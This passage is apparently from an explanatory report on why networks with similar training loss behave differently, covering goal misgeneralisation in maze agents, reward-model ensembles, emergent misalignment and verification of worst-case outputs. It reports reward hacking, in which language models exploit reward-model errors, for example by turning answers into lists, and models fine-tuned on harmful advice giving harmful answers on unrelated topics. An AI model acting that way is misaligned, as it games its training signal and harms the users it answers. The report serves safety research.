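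Developers may be able to detect such cases without labels by measuring how often two networks agree with each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, agreement follows the same line. On Camelyon17 and a set of wildlife photographs, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. If agreement does not follow a line, therefore, ordinary accuracy may be a poor guide.

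Networks that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on changed data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found this pattern in earlier results on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, all with severe changes to the data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to produce this pattern, and they prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on changed data under such conditions. In these cases, a developer who picks the network with the highest accuracy on familiar data may pick one of the worst for changed data.

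### Which object does a maze agent go to?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) can fail on changed inputs by navigating competently to something its developers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it usually followed colour rather than shape.

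Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with over 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They used smaller mazes without dead ends, which cut training time per agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. The seed set both an agent's starting weights and the mazes it trained on, which came from the same source for all agents.

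The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes and recorded which object it reached first. Because agents sometimes cross an object by accident, they counted reaching the same object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference. They also recorded the number of steps, to tell whether an agent had changed its goal or lost its skill. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

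Most agents went to the gem when given a red line and a yellow gem, and several showed no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem, mostly without losing any skill. Some agents navigated much worse when the line was blue.

How computers store colour largely explains this. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. All these methods work equally well in training. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red grid cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid can detect both, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these are the agents that went to the green line.

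They then trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so something else must matter too. For instance, one agent chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the gem, which suggests that it used shape as well as colour.

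For a third experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and gave each agent 11 different choices. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. The researchers searched many measurements for oddities, so finding some is not surprising. But they measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, so measurement error cannot explain a strong preference.

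Behaviour outside the training conditions can still follow a consistent pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave 108 maze agents different training histories, training some to reach one object and others to reach two objects in successive stages. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and used some of the pairs to give each object a score for that agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

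Shape tended to matter more than colour in these agents, the reverse of the 2021 result. Agents also continued to be attracted to features from the first training stage after the second. Brown and Young built a simple model of training that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained only one agent for each history, so their results do not show how much difference a new seed would make.

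### How an average can hide two groups

Runs that differ only in their seed sometimes split into successes and failures with little in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers. They trained 200 copies of each size of network on problems of length up to 35 and tested them on problems of length 40. At many sizes, one group of copies solved a large share of the longer problems and another group solved very few.

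Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and that larger networks succeed more often:

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Score of the middle run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 80% | 72% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but no run scores near 36% or 54%. A researcher who trains one network of each size will probably see a sudden jump from 0% to 90% and may conclude that the ability requires a certain size. In this example, only the probability of success changes with size, and it changes gradually.

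A task can also require a minimum network size. In a counting task, every one-layer network trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers was nearly perfect at those lengths but failed on sequences of 60. In the addition task, Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of networks when they scored them by loss, which changes smoothly, so the split is not just a result of marking each answer as entirely right or entirely wrong.

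Their grammar experiment gives the clearest example of two different solutions to the same task. The networks learned to turn statements into questions. One possible rule is to move the first "can" or "can't" to the front, and another is to move the one that belongs to the main verb. Both rules turn "The dog can chase the cat that can swim" into "Can the dog chase the cat that can swim?" For "The dog that can't swim can run", only the second rule gives the correct question, "Can the dog that can't swim run?" Both rules gave the same result for every question example in the training data, although other sentences in the data gave indirect evidence about the structure of English.

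When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 six-layer networks scored 100% on the second kind of question and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. The larger networks were more consistent, but the seed determined which rule each one followed. Zhao and colleagues also found two groups when they randomised the last layers of a pretrained language model and trained it further, although its general training loss showed only one group.

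Reporting the median of several runs can also hide failures. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image networks to judge whether two objects were identical. Their best network, trained on squiggles, had a median accuracy above 95% on each of three new types of object, but one of its five runs did much worse on all three. So did two of another network's five runs. Each network's runs differed only in the order of the training examples. Five runs are too few to estimate how common such failures are, because one failure in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%.

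### Disagreement about individuals

Networks that differ only in their training seed can have the same average accuracy and still be wrong about different inputs. In Jordan's experiment, 36% of the networks labeled one CIFAR-10 test image correctly. If that input were a loan application, the applicant's result would depend on the seed.

Apicella and colleagues measured this in their pools of 100 networks, using only networks within 3 points of the best accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for as many as half of the test images, at least two of these networks gave different labels. On Fashion-MNIST, the share was typically below 20%. These figures are higher than the disagreement between any two particular networks, because an image counts even if only one network labels it differently from the rest.

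In some high-stakes cases, models that perform nearly equally well agree more than theory requires. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a person will return to prison after release. They built 78 alternative scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups of people. These rules add up points for each characteristic and are not neural networks.

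On people released in 2019, two randomly chosen rules gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. The disagreements mostly concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo also prove a lower limit on the average agreement. For a large number of models with an average error rate e, it is approximately

1 − 2e(1 − e)

Singh and Castillo's basic scoring rules had an error rate of about 35%. At that rate, 78 models could agree with one another as little as 54% of the time, but the rules agreed much more often because they tended to make the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements for the rules may have contributed to this agreement. For example, they required that a worse value on a risk factor never lower a person's score, which excluded many rules that would otherwise have qualified.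 Neural networks without such requirements may disagree more.

One proposal for settling the disagreements is to give each person the lowest score from any of the rules. Compared with the basic scoring rules, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders wrongly labelled as unlikely to reoffend from 17% to 31%.

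Rules that agree about most people can still all be wrong about some of them. If one rule is wrong about 35% of people and all the rules agree about 70%, then every rule makes the same wrong prediction for at least 5% of people.

### What agreement between runs can miss

If two copies give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, but two copies that agree may both be wrong for the same reason. In the earlier network f(x) = x + a·max(0, x − 2), for example, if every run starts with a = 5, they all output 8 at x = 3, where the right answer is 3. The networks in the fragility theorem of Vardi and colleagues also share a weakness, regardless of seed.

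Varying only the seed samples models from a single training procedure, a limit that Apicella and colleagues acknowledge for their own pools. A developer who tests 100 seeds and then changes the procedure can't assume the earlier results still apply.

Detecting rare outcomes requires many runs. If one agent in 512 behaves in a certain way, 100 runs have an 82% chance of including no such agent, and ten runs have a 98% chance. Even 512 runs with no cases would show, with 95% confidence, only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 0.6% of runs, and only for the inputs tested. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train 512 agents because each took 40 minutes. They consider the same experiment infeasible for the most advanced AI models.

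## Reward models and language models trained to similar loss

Developers usually build a large language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts the network with a much smaller dataset, such as examples of good answers. Few people can afford to repeat a large model's pretraining with a new seed, but researchers have done this with smaller models, and they have fine-tuned large models many times.

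### What a reward model learns

No one can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers often train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model r gives each answer y to a prompt x a number, and training fits those numbers to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))))

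When one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it, and with a three-point lead the prediction is 95%. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged, and no number of comparisons can determine the overall level. This does no harm when the model ranks answers to a single prompt. But the comparisons also do little to constrain the scores of answers unlike any that people compared, so models with similar loss can rank those answers differently.

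Developers use a reward model's scores to improve a language model's answers. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's parameters to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Both methods favour answers with high scores, including those that score high only because the reward model is wrong. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking.

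In this invented example, three reward models score three answers to the same question:

| Answer | True quality | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Vague | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Polite but off the topic | 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |

Model A scores two of the three answers exactly right but overrates the worst one, so best-of-3 selection with model A returns it. The other two models don't share this error, so averaging the three models' scores still picks the correct answer.

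Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one triggers an error specific to one reward model. If 2% of answers trigger such an error, a batch of two contains at least one of them about 4% of the time, and a batch of 64 about 73% of the time. Still, best-of-n selection can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit and can make a one-in-a-million kind of answer typical. The reward model then has to score answers far from its training data.

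### Twenty-five reward models with similar accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models disagree about the answers that this process selects. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models. They repeated this for three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing faithful summaries of news articles.

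On data like their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones matched people's choices 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. Eisenstein and colleagues then used each model to pick the best of n summaries and scored that pick with the other models. The table gives the average scores for the largest models.

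| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that picked | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

All the scores rise with the number of candidate summaries, so the selection does find summaries that other models also score higher. But with 64 candidates, the gain in the selecting model's score is about a third larger than the gain in scores from models with different pretraining. Models that share its pretraining show gains in between, which suggests that they share some of its errors. The gap does not disappear in larger models.

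Given 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining picked the same one 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models with different pretraining and 6% by chance. Reinforcement learning lowered agreement further, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

The pretraining seed set both the starting parameters and the sample of text that each copy saw, so the experiment does not separate their effects. In either case, training on the same human comparisons did not eliminate the differences that came from pretraining.

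### What averaging fixes

Averaging five reward models improved best-of-64 selection of Reddit summaries. A larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with selection by a single model, 87.3% with the average of five models that had the same pretraining, and 90.0% with the average of five that had different pretraining.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. With one of the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger T5 model's average score for the summaries from −0.40 to −1.78, even though training raised the smaller model's own score. With five differently pretrained reward models, the same change lowered the T5 model's score only from −0.37 to −0.82. The T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the others, so its scores may not reflect all of the damage. A separate language model that was not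 trained on those comparisons detected more reward hacking.

Averaging five reward models left some errors in place because all five made them. About 8% of the assistant answers in the human comparison data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the average, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries, which training rewarded for accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers.

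Suppose the invented example has a fourth answer, a long list with a true quality of 3, and all three models give it a score of 8. Picking the answer with the highest average score now selects the list. Because the models agree on its score, checking for disagreement between them would not reveal the error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error that is the sum of a shared part c and a private part u, all independent of one another. Then

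variance of the average model's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Averaging more models shrinks the part of the error that is private to each model but not the part they share, and disagreement between models measures only the private part. If each part has a variance of 0.5, the error variance is 1 for one model and 0.625 for four, and it never falls below 0.5 however many are added. In a test with real reward models, four of them reduced the error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have. That test used another reward model as the ground truth. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in such a substitute cannot be distinguished from errors shared by all the tested models, so the true figure could be higher than 1.5.

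Errors that reward models share can't be detected from their scores alone. If three models each give a list an 8 when it deserves a 3, their scores are the same as those of three accurate models rating a list that deserves an 8. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as human judgement or questions with checkable answers.

Such evidence can support a guarantee, but a useful one requires a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much selection can reduce quality, using the range of the scores and a measured variance. When they applied it to school mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the scoring range. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

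### Moving less where the models disagree

Disagreement among models can still be useful against errors they don't share. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged more than 4, which is a typical spread of about two points. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores also varied substantially across models, so the disagreement was not just a matter of some models giving higher scores overall.

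The ten reward models were output layers on one shared network, which Banerjee and colleagues froze before training the layers together for half a pass through the data. Some of the spread may therefore be left over from the layers' starting weights. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that ten separately pretrained networks would also differ in ways that don't show up when the models share a network.

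Their remedy is to make changes expensive where the scores are uncertain. For each answer y to a prompt x, training maximises

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here σ² is the variance of the scores, π is the probability that the language model now gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave at the start. If an answer has become twice as likely, the penalty is 0.69 when the variance of its scores is 1 and 2.77 when the variance is 4. The language model can therefore raise an answer's probability more freely when the reward models agree on its score.

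Banerjee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 80 times with the cautious method and 80 times with the ordinary one, then scored the results with a larger reward model. The ordinary method produced a model worse than the starting one in 29% of runs, compared with 5% for the cautious method. Average scores were about the same. Their theory assumes that errors are independent and average to zero, so it doesn't cover shared errors such as favoring lists.

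*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes reasoning models that developers trained first on fixed data, with a penalty for diverging from a reference model, and then with a reward model. The paper reports that a stronger penalty in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second when the hacking relies on unfamiliar inputs, although developers usually assume that it makes the second stage safer.

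### Language models that differ only in their seed

The language models themselves also vary between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured this variation throughout pretraining. The models came from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The study compared the predictions of five runs per size for 4,662 tokens of text.

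The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities p and q for the next token s:

KL = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s))

It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives two possible tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and over contexts, and found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models are learning | Predictions from different seeds |
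|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little; all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly change |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Quickly become more alike |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Quickly become less alike |
| 2,000 onwards | How to use longer contexts | Slowly become more alike in larger models |

The loss falls throughout training, even while the models' predictions diverge. For example, suppose two models both give the right word a 10% chance in each of two contexts. One model then raises that chance to 80% in the first context, and the other raises it to 80% in the second. Each model's average loss falls from 2.30 to 1.26, but their predictions now differ in both contexts.

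In the last phase, the larger models became similar again faster. The smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started. Common words and function words such as "the" and "of" became stable, while nouns, verbs and adjectives continued to vary. On rare tokens, the models were less alike after training than before it. This barely shows in the average loss, because such tokens are rare.

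These models are tiny by current standards. The larger ones in the study were more consistent, but the results do not show whether the differences would disappear in much larger models.

### When fine-tuning brings out the differences

Pretrained models with similar losses can behave very differently after the same fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed. After fine-tuning on the same task, most did well on familiar examples, with a median accuracy of 89%. Their accuracy on a different kind of example varied by a factor of 7.2, even among models whose pretraining losses were within 5% of one another.

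Only 15 of the 278 models generalised well, and choosing those with the lowest pretraining loss did not help find them. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two generalised well, and a random choice of 27 would have included one or two.

The random seed used in fine-tuning can also affect how a model behaves on unfamiliar data. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on examples similar to the training data. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

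According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the more successful of these copies used grammar, while the others mostly checked whether the two sentences shared the same words. They also found that the two groups lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore reach either of two solutions from the same pretrained model.

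### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can change its behaviour on other subjects too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers got the same effect with risky financial advice and bad medical advice.

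A model trained only on examples of bad advice about money can fit them in at least two ways. It could learn to give bad advice only about money, or about everything. Both solutions can have the same low loss, so which one the model learns depends on what training favours. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found the broad solution more stable than the narrow one and much easier to reach.

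Zhang and colleagues looked for a training run that would end at a better solution. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size at each point in training. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, while others repeatedly made them large again, which might push a run out of one minimum and into another. A separate language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to unrelated questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

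A run that behaves better may have learned less from the harmful data. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues considered only pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score. The Max Score Difference is the largest gap in score among these pairs. Suppose three runs have losses of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 and scores of 60, 55 and 58. The third run has a lower loss than the second and scores 3 points higher, so that pair counts. The first run has the highest score but also the highest loss, so neither of its pairs counts, and the Max Score Difference is 3.

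Because the measure picks out the largest gap, chance differences between runs inflate it. The gaps in harmlessness shrank as Zhang and colleagues used more questions:

| Number of questions | Everyday questions | Questions that test for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | not measured |
| 320 | not measured | 2.1 |

A gap of 2 to 4 points out of 100 is too small to suggest a different solution. With 320 questions, training loss also predicted behaviour well (a correlation of 0.75). Runs that fitted the harmful advice more closely tended to give more harmful answers to other questions.

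A narrow solution may still be reachable. Zhang and colleagues note that all their runs may have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that share the problem. They tried the schedules on only one model and one dataset, and trained only a small set of added weights. The BERT copies show that separate minima with different behaviour can exist after fine-tuning, but changing the schedule may be a poor way to find them. Changing the data is more direct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models generalise the harmful behaviour too broadly because the fine-tuning examples are not varied enough to show where it should stop.

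Experiments on recovery need similar care with the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful financial advice, then safe advice, then harmful advice again. The model first became misaligned, as in earlier studies. It then seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of harmful advice had little effect.

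The safe answers, however, were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of harmful advice made the model misbehave again. Because length and safety had changed together in the original data, the recovery did not prove that the model had learned to be safe. Rao and colleagues tested one model, mostly on one dataset. They did reproduce the misalignment, so their result casts more doubt on how easily it goes away than on whether it occurs.

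### How far pretraining decides the result

Fine-tuning data can also fail to remove preferences that a model picked up in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They used each reward model to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the Llama model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma model to versions of "Love". More generally, the Llama models favoured words about achievement and the Gemma models favoured words about relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference before reward-model training.

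Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. About 100,000 comparisons mostly removed the gap for this pair, but not for a reward model built on a third model family, Qwen. Another developer's pair still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve parts of the original model.

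Neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a wrong answer, so these differences are not errors. They show that a few hundred thousand comparisons can fail to determine a preference that pretraining on trillions of tokens has already set. Zhang and colleagues found weaker signs of pretraining's influence in misaligned models. Questions that drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning tended to be ones the pretrained model had also answered more harmfully, with an average correlation of about 0.3.

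Pretraining therefore narrows the choice among solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, which makes large models more predictable than one would expect from their number of spare parameters. But pretraining may favour the wrong solution. Every schedule that Zhang and colleagues tried led to broad misbehaviour, and all five differently pretrained reward models could reward the same unhelpful lists. In both cases, repeating the training would have produced models that behaved alike but were still unsafe.

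## Computing the worst-case output of one trained network

Before training, a developer cannot know which of many possible networks training will produce. After training, the parameters are fixed, and so is the network's worst output over any stated region of inputs. A computer can calculate that output, or at least bound it, without using the training data or the random seed.

As before, V(θ) is the largest safety margin over a region R, and a positive margin means an unsafe output. An upper bound on V(θ) of zero or less proves that the network is safe on R, and a single input with a positive margin proves that it isn't.

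### Why testing cannot prove safety

Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a network fails, but it can't show that no failing input exists. If a developer tests 10,000 random inputs from R and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 for inputs drawn in the same way.

A gradient search looks for failures more efficiently, but it can miss them too. It starts from an ordinary input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the margin fastest. The three-neuron bump described earlier is zero except between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. If the rest of the network's output is constant, a search that starts at x = 0.2 has no slope to follow and never finds the bump. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems with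 planted failures that gradient search has trouble finding. The organisers use them to catch verification tools that wrongly report a proof.

### Interval bounds and branch-and-bound

This network has one input and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and outputs above 1.6 are unsafe. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, then stays at 1. The largest output is therefore 1, so the network is safe, with a worst margin of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

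Interval bounds provide a proof without a graph by passing the whole range of inputs through the network one operation at a time. If x is between −1 and 1, then max(0, x + 1) is between 0 and 2, and max(0, x) is between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but 2 is above the limit of 1.6, so they don't show whether the output can exceed that limit. They are loose because they combine values that never occur together. For the upper bound, max(0, x + 1) equals 2 only at x = 1, while max(0, x) equals 0 only when x is zero or negative.

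Branch-and-bound splits an undecided range, or box, into smaller boxes and computes new bounds for each.

| Range of x | max(0, x + 1) | max(0, x) | Bounds on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | Undecided, so split |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Safe |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Undecided, so split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Safe |
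| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Safe |

The three safe boxes cover every x from −1 to 1, so the proof is complete. If the limit were 0.9 instead, the single input x = 0.5 would prove the network unsafe, because its output is 1.

The work grows as the limit approaches the true worst output. To the right of zero, a box of width w gives an upper bound of 1 + w. A limit of 1.01 would therefore require boxes no wider than 0.01 there, and repeated halving would produce 128 of them.

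Watanabe ran the same procedure on a ReLU network whose worst margin was about −0.05. The first bounds placed the worst margin between −0.05 and 0.99, so they did not show whether the network was safe. Watanabe then proved it safe by splitting the region into 31 boxes.

### Tighter bounds

Splitting the input range works poorly when a network has many input coordinates. Halving each of 30 coordinates once produces over a billion boxes. Tools for larger networks therefore track how each neuron depends on the input, instead of only the range of values the neuron can take.

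The method CROWN encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For any slope α from 0 to 1, the neuron max(0, x) lies on or above the line αx. In the example above, max(0, x + 1) equals x + 1 over the whole range, so

f(x) ≤ x + 1 − αx

With α = 0, the right side reaches 2 at x = 1, as the interval bound did. With α = 1, it equals 1 everywhere, which proves the network safe without splitting. A version called α-CROWN uses gradient descent to find the slopes that give the tightest bound.

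If no slopes give a tight enough bound, the tool can split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron is on and one where it is off. In each case the neuron's output is exactly a linear function of its input, so it adds no looseness to the bound. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, but good bounds often settle a group of cases at once.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, also describe an exact method that gives these cases to a general optimisation program. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program chooses a number b, either 0 or 1, and an output h that satisfies

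h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b = 1, these constraints force h to equal the ReLU's input z, and if b = 0, they force h to be 0, so h is always the ReLU's output. Solving the program then gives the exact worst case, but this takes too long for large networks.

The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much splitting helps. Its main track had 3,373 problems, and each was to determine whether one network is safe over one region. A deliberately simple tool, which used gradient search followed by CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, found 1,007 failures and 544 proofs of safety. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which also uses splitting, found 1,182 failures and 1,982 proofs. Search alone was therefore enough to find most of the failures, but most of the proofs needed more than the simple tool's bounds. Part of the gap is because the simple tool produced results on fewer sets of problems.

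### Training against the worst case

Training can also use these bounds, because their gradients show how to change the parameters to lower the bounds. The earlier network f(x) = x + a·max(0, x − 2), with training inputs between −2 and 2, is an example. The ordinary loss does not depend on a, so gradient descent on that loss never changes a. Suppose a starts at 10 and outputs above 4 are unsafe for inputs between −2 and 3. In that range, x is at most 3 and the ReLU is at most 1, so the output is at most 3 + a = 13. If the loss includes a penalty on the amount by which this bound exceeds 4, gradient descent lowers a until it reaches 1, and the fit to the training data stays perfect.

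This prevents dangerous outputs outside the training data's support that more data of the same kind would still allow, but only within the chosen range. With a = 1, the output at x = 100 is still 198.

Giraud and colleagues applied such a penalty to networks that predict nearly the cheapest way for a power grid to meet a given demand for electricity within limits on generators, voltages and lines. They trained the networks on 40,000 demand scenarios and tested them on 5,000 others, for grids with between 57 and 793 connection points. They used CROWN to bound the worst violation of each limit across all combinations of loads between 60% and 100% of their normal values, and the penalty was an average of these bounds. After training, they ran a more thorough verifier on each network.

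The table shows the largest violation of a generator's power limit for the networks that predict voltages. The numbers are in "per unit", the relative scale that power engineers use.

| Connection points | Ordinary training, worst in tests | Ordinary training, verified bound | With penalty, worst in tests | With penalty, verified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
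| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

A verified bound is an upper limit on the worst violation, and for the ordinary networks it is very loose. Giraud and colleagues stopped each calculation after 100 or 300 seconds, before the bounds had finished tightening. For the largest grid, the true worst violation therefore lies between 0.75 and 3,820 with ordinary training, and between 0.76 and 4.66 with the penalty. The worst violations found in tests hardly improved with the penalty, and on the smallest grid they increased. The penalty clearly made the networks easier to bound, but the table does not show that the true worst violation fell by a factor of about 800, as the bound for the largest grid did.

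For a second type of network, which predicts generator settings directly, the tests found no violations of this limit on any grid. The verified bounds for the same limit ranged from 2.37 to 38.86 without the penalty and from 1.14 to 16.50 with it. A developer who relied on the tests would have seen no violations, although the bounds did not rule out large ones.

In some cases the penalty led to a proof that a limit is never violated. On the smallest grid, the bound on line overloads fell from 10.96 to zero, so the network's predicted voltages don't imply an overloaded line for any demand in the range. The remaining generator violations are easier to deal with, because operators can cap a generator's setting but can't cap voltages or line flows in the same way. On the largest grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53.0 to 0.35, which Giraud and colleagues think may still be too high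 for widespread use.

Because the penalty is an average, it can leave a few large violations. On the grid with 118 connection points, the verified violation was below 0.5% of capacity for over 70% of generator limits, but for one generator it was 10.83%. On the largest grid, the penalty also reduced the average match between predicted and actual power at individual loads from 89.5% to 84.9% and made training take 42% longer.

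Image classifiers trained with similar bounds lose more accuracy. In work by Ladner and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that the label stays correct if every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could give a proof for 35.5%. Each proof covers only small changes to one test image, so a new image needs a new proof.

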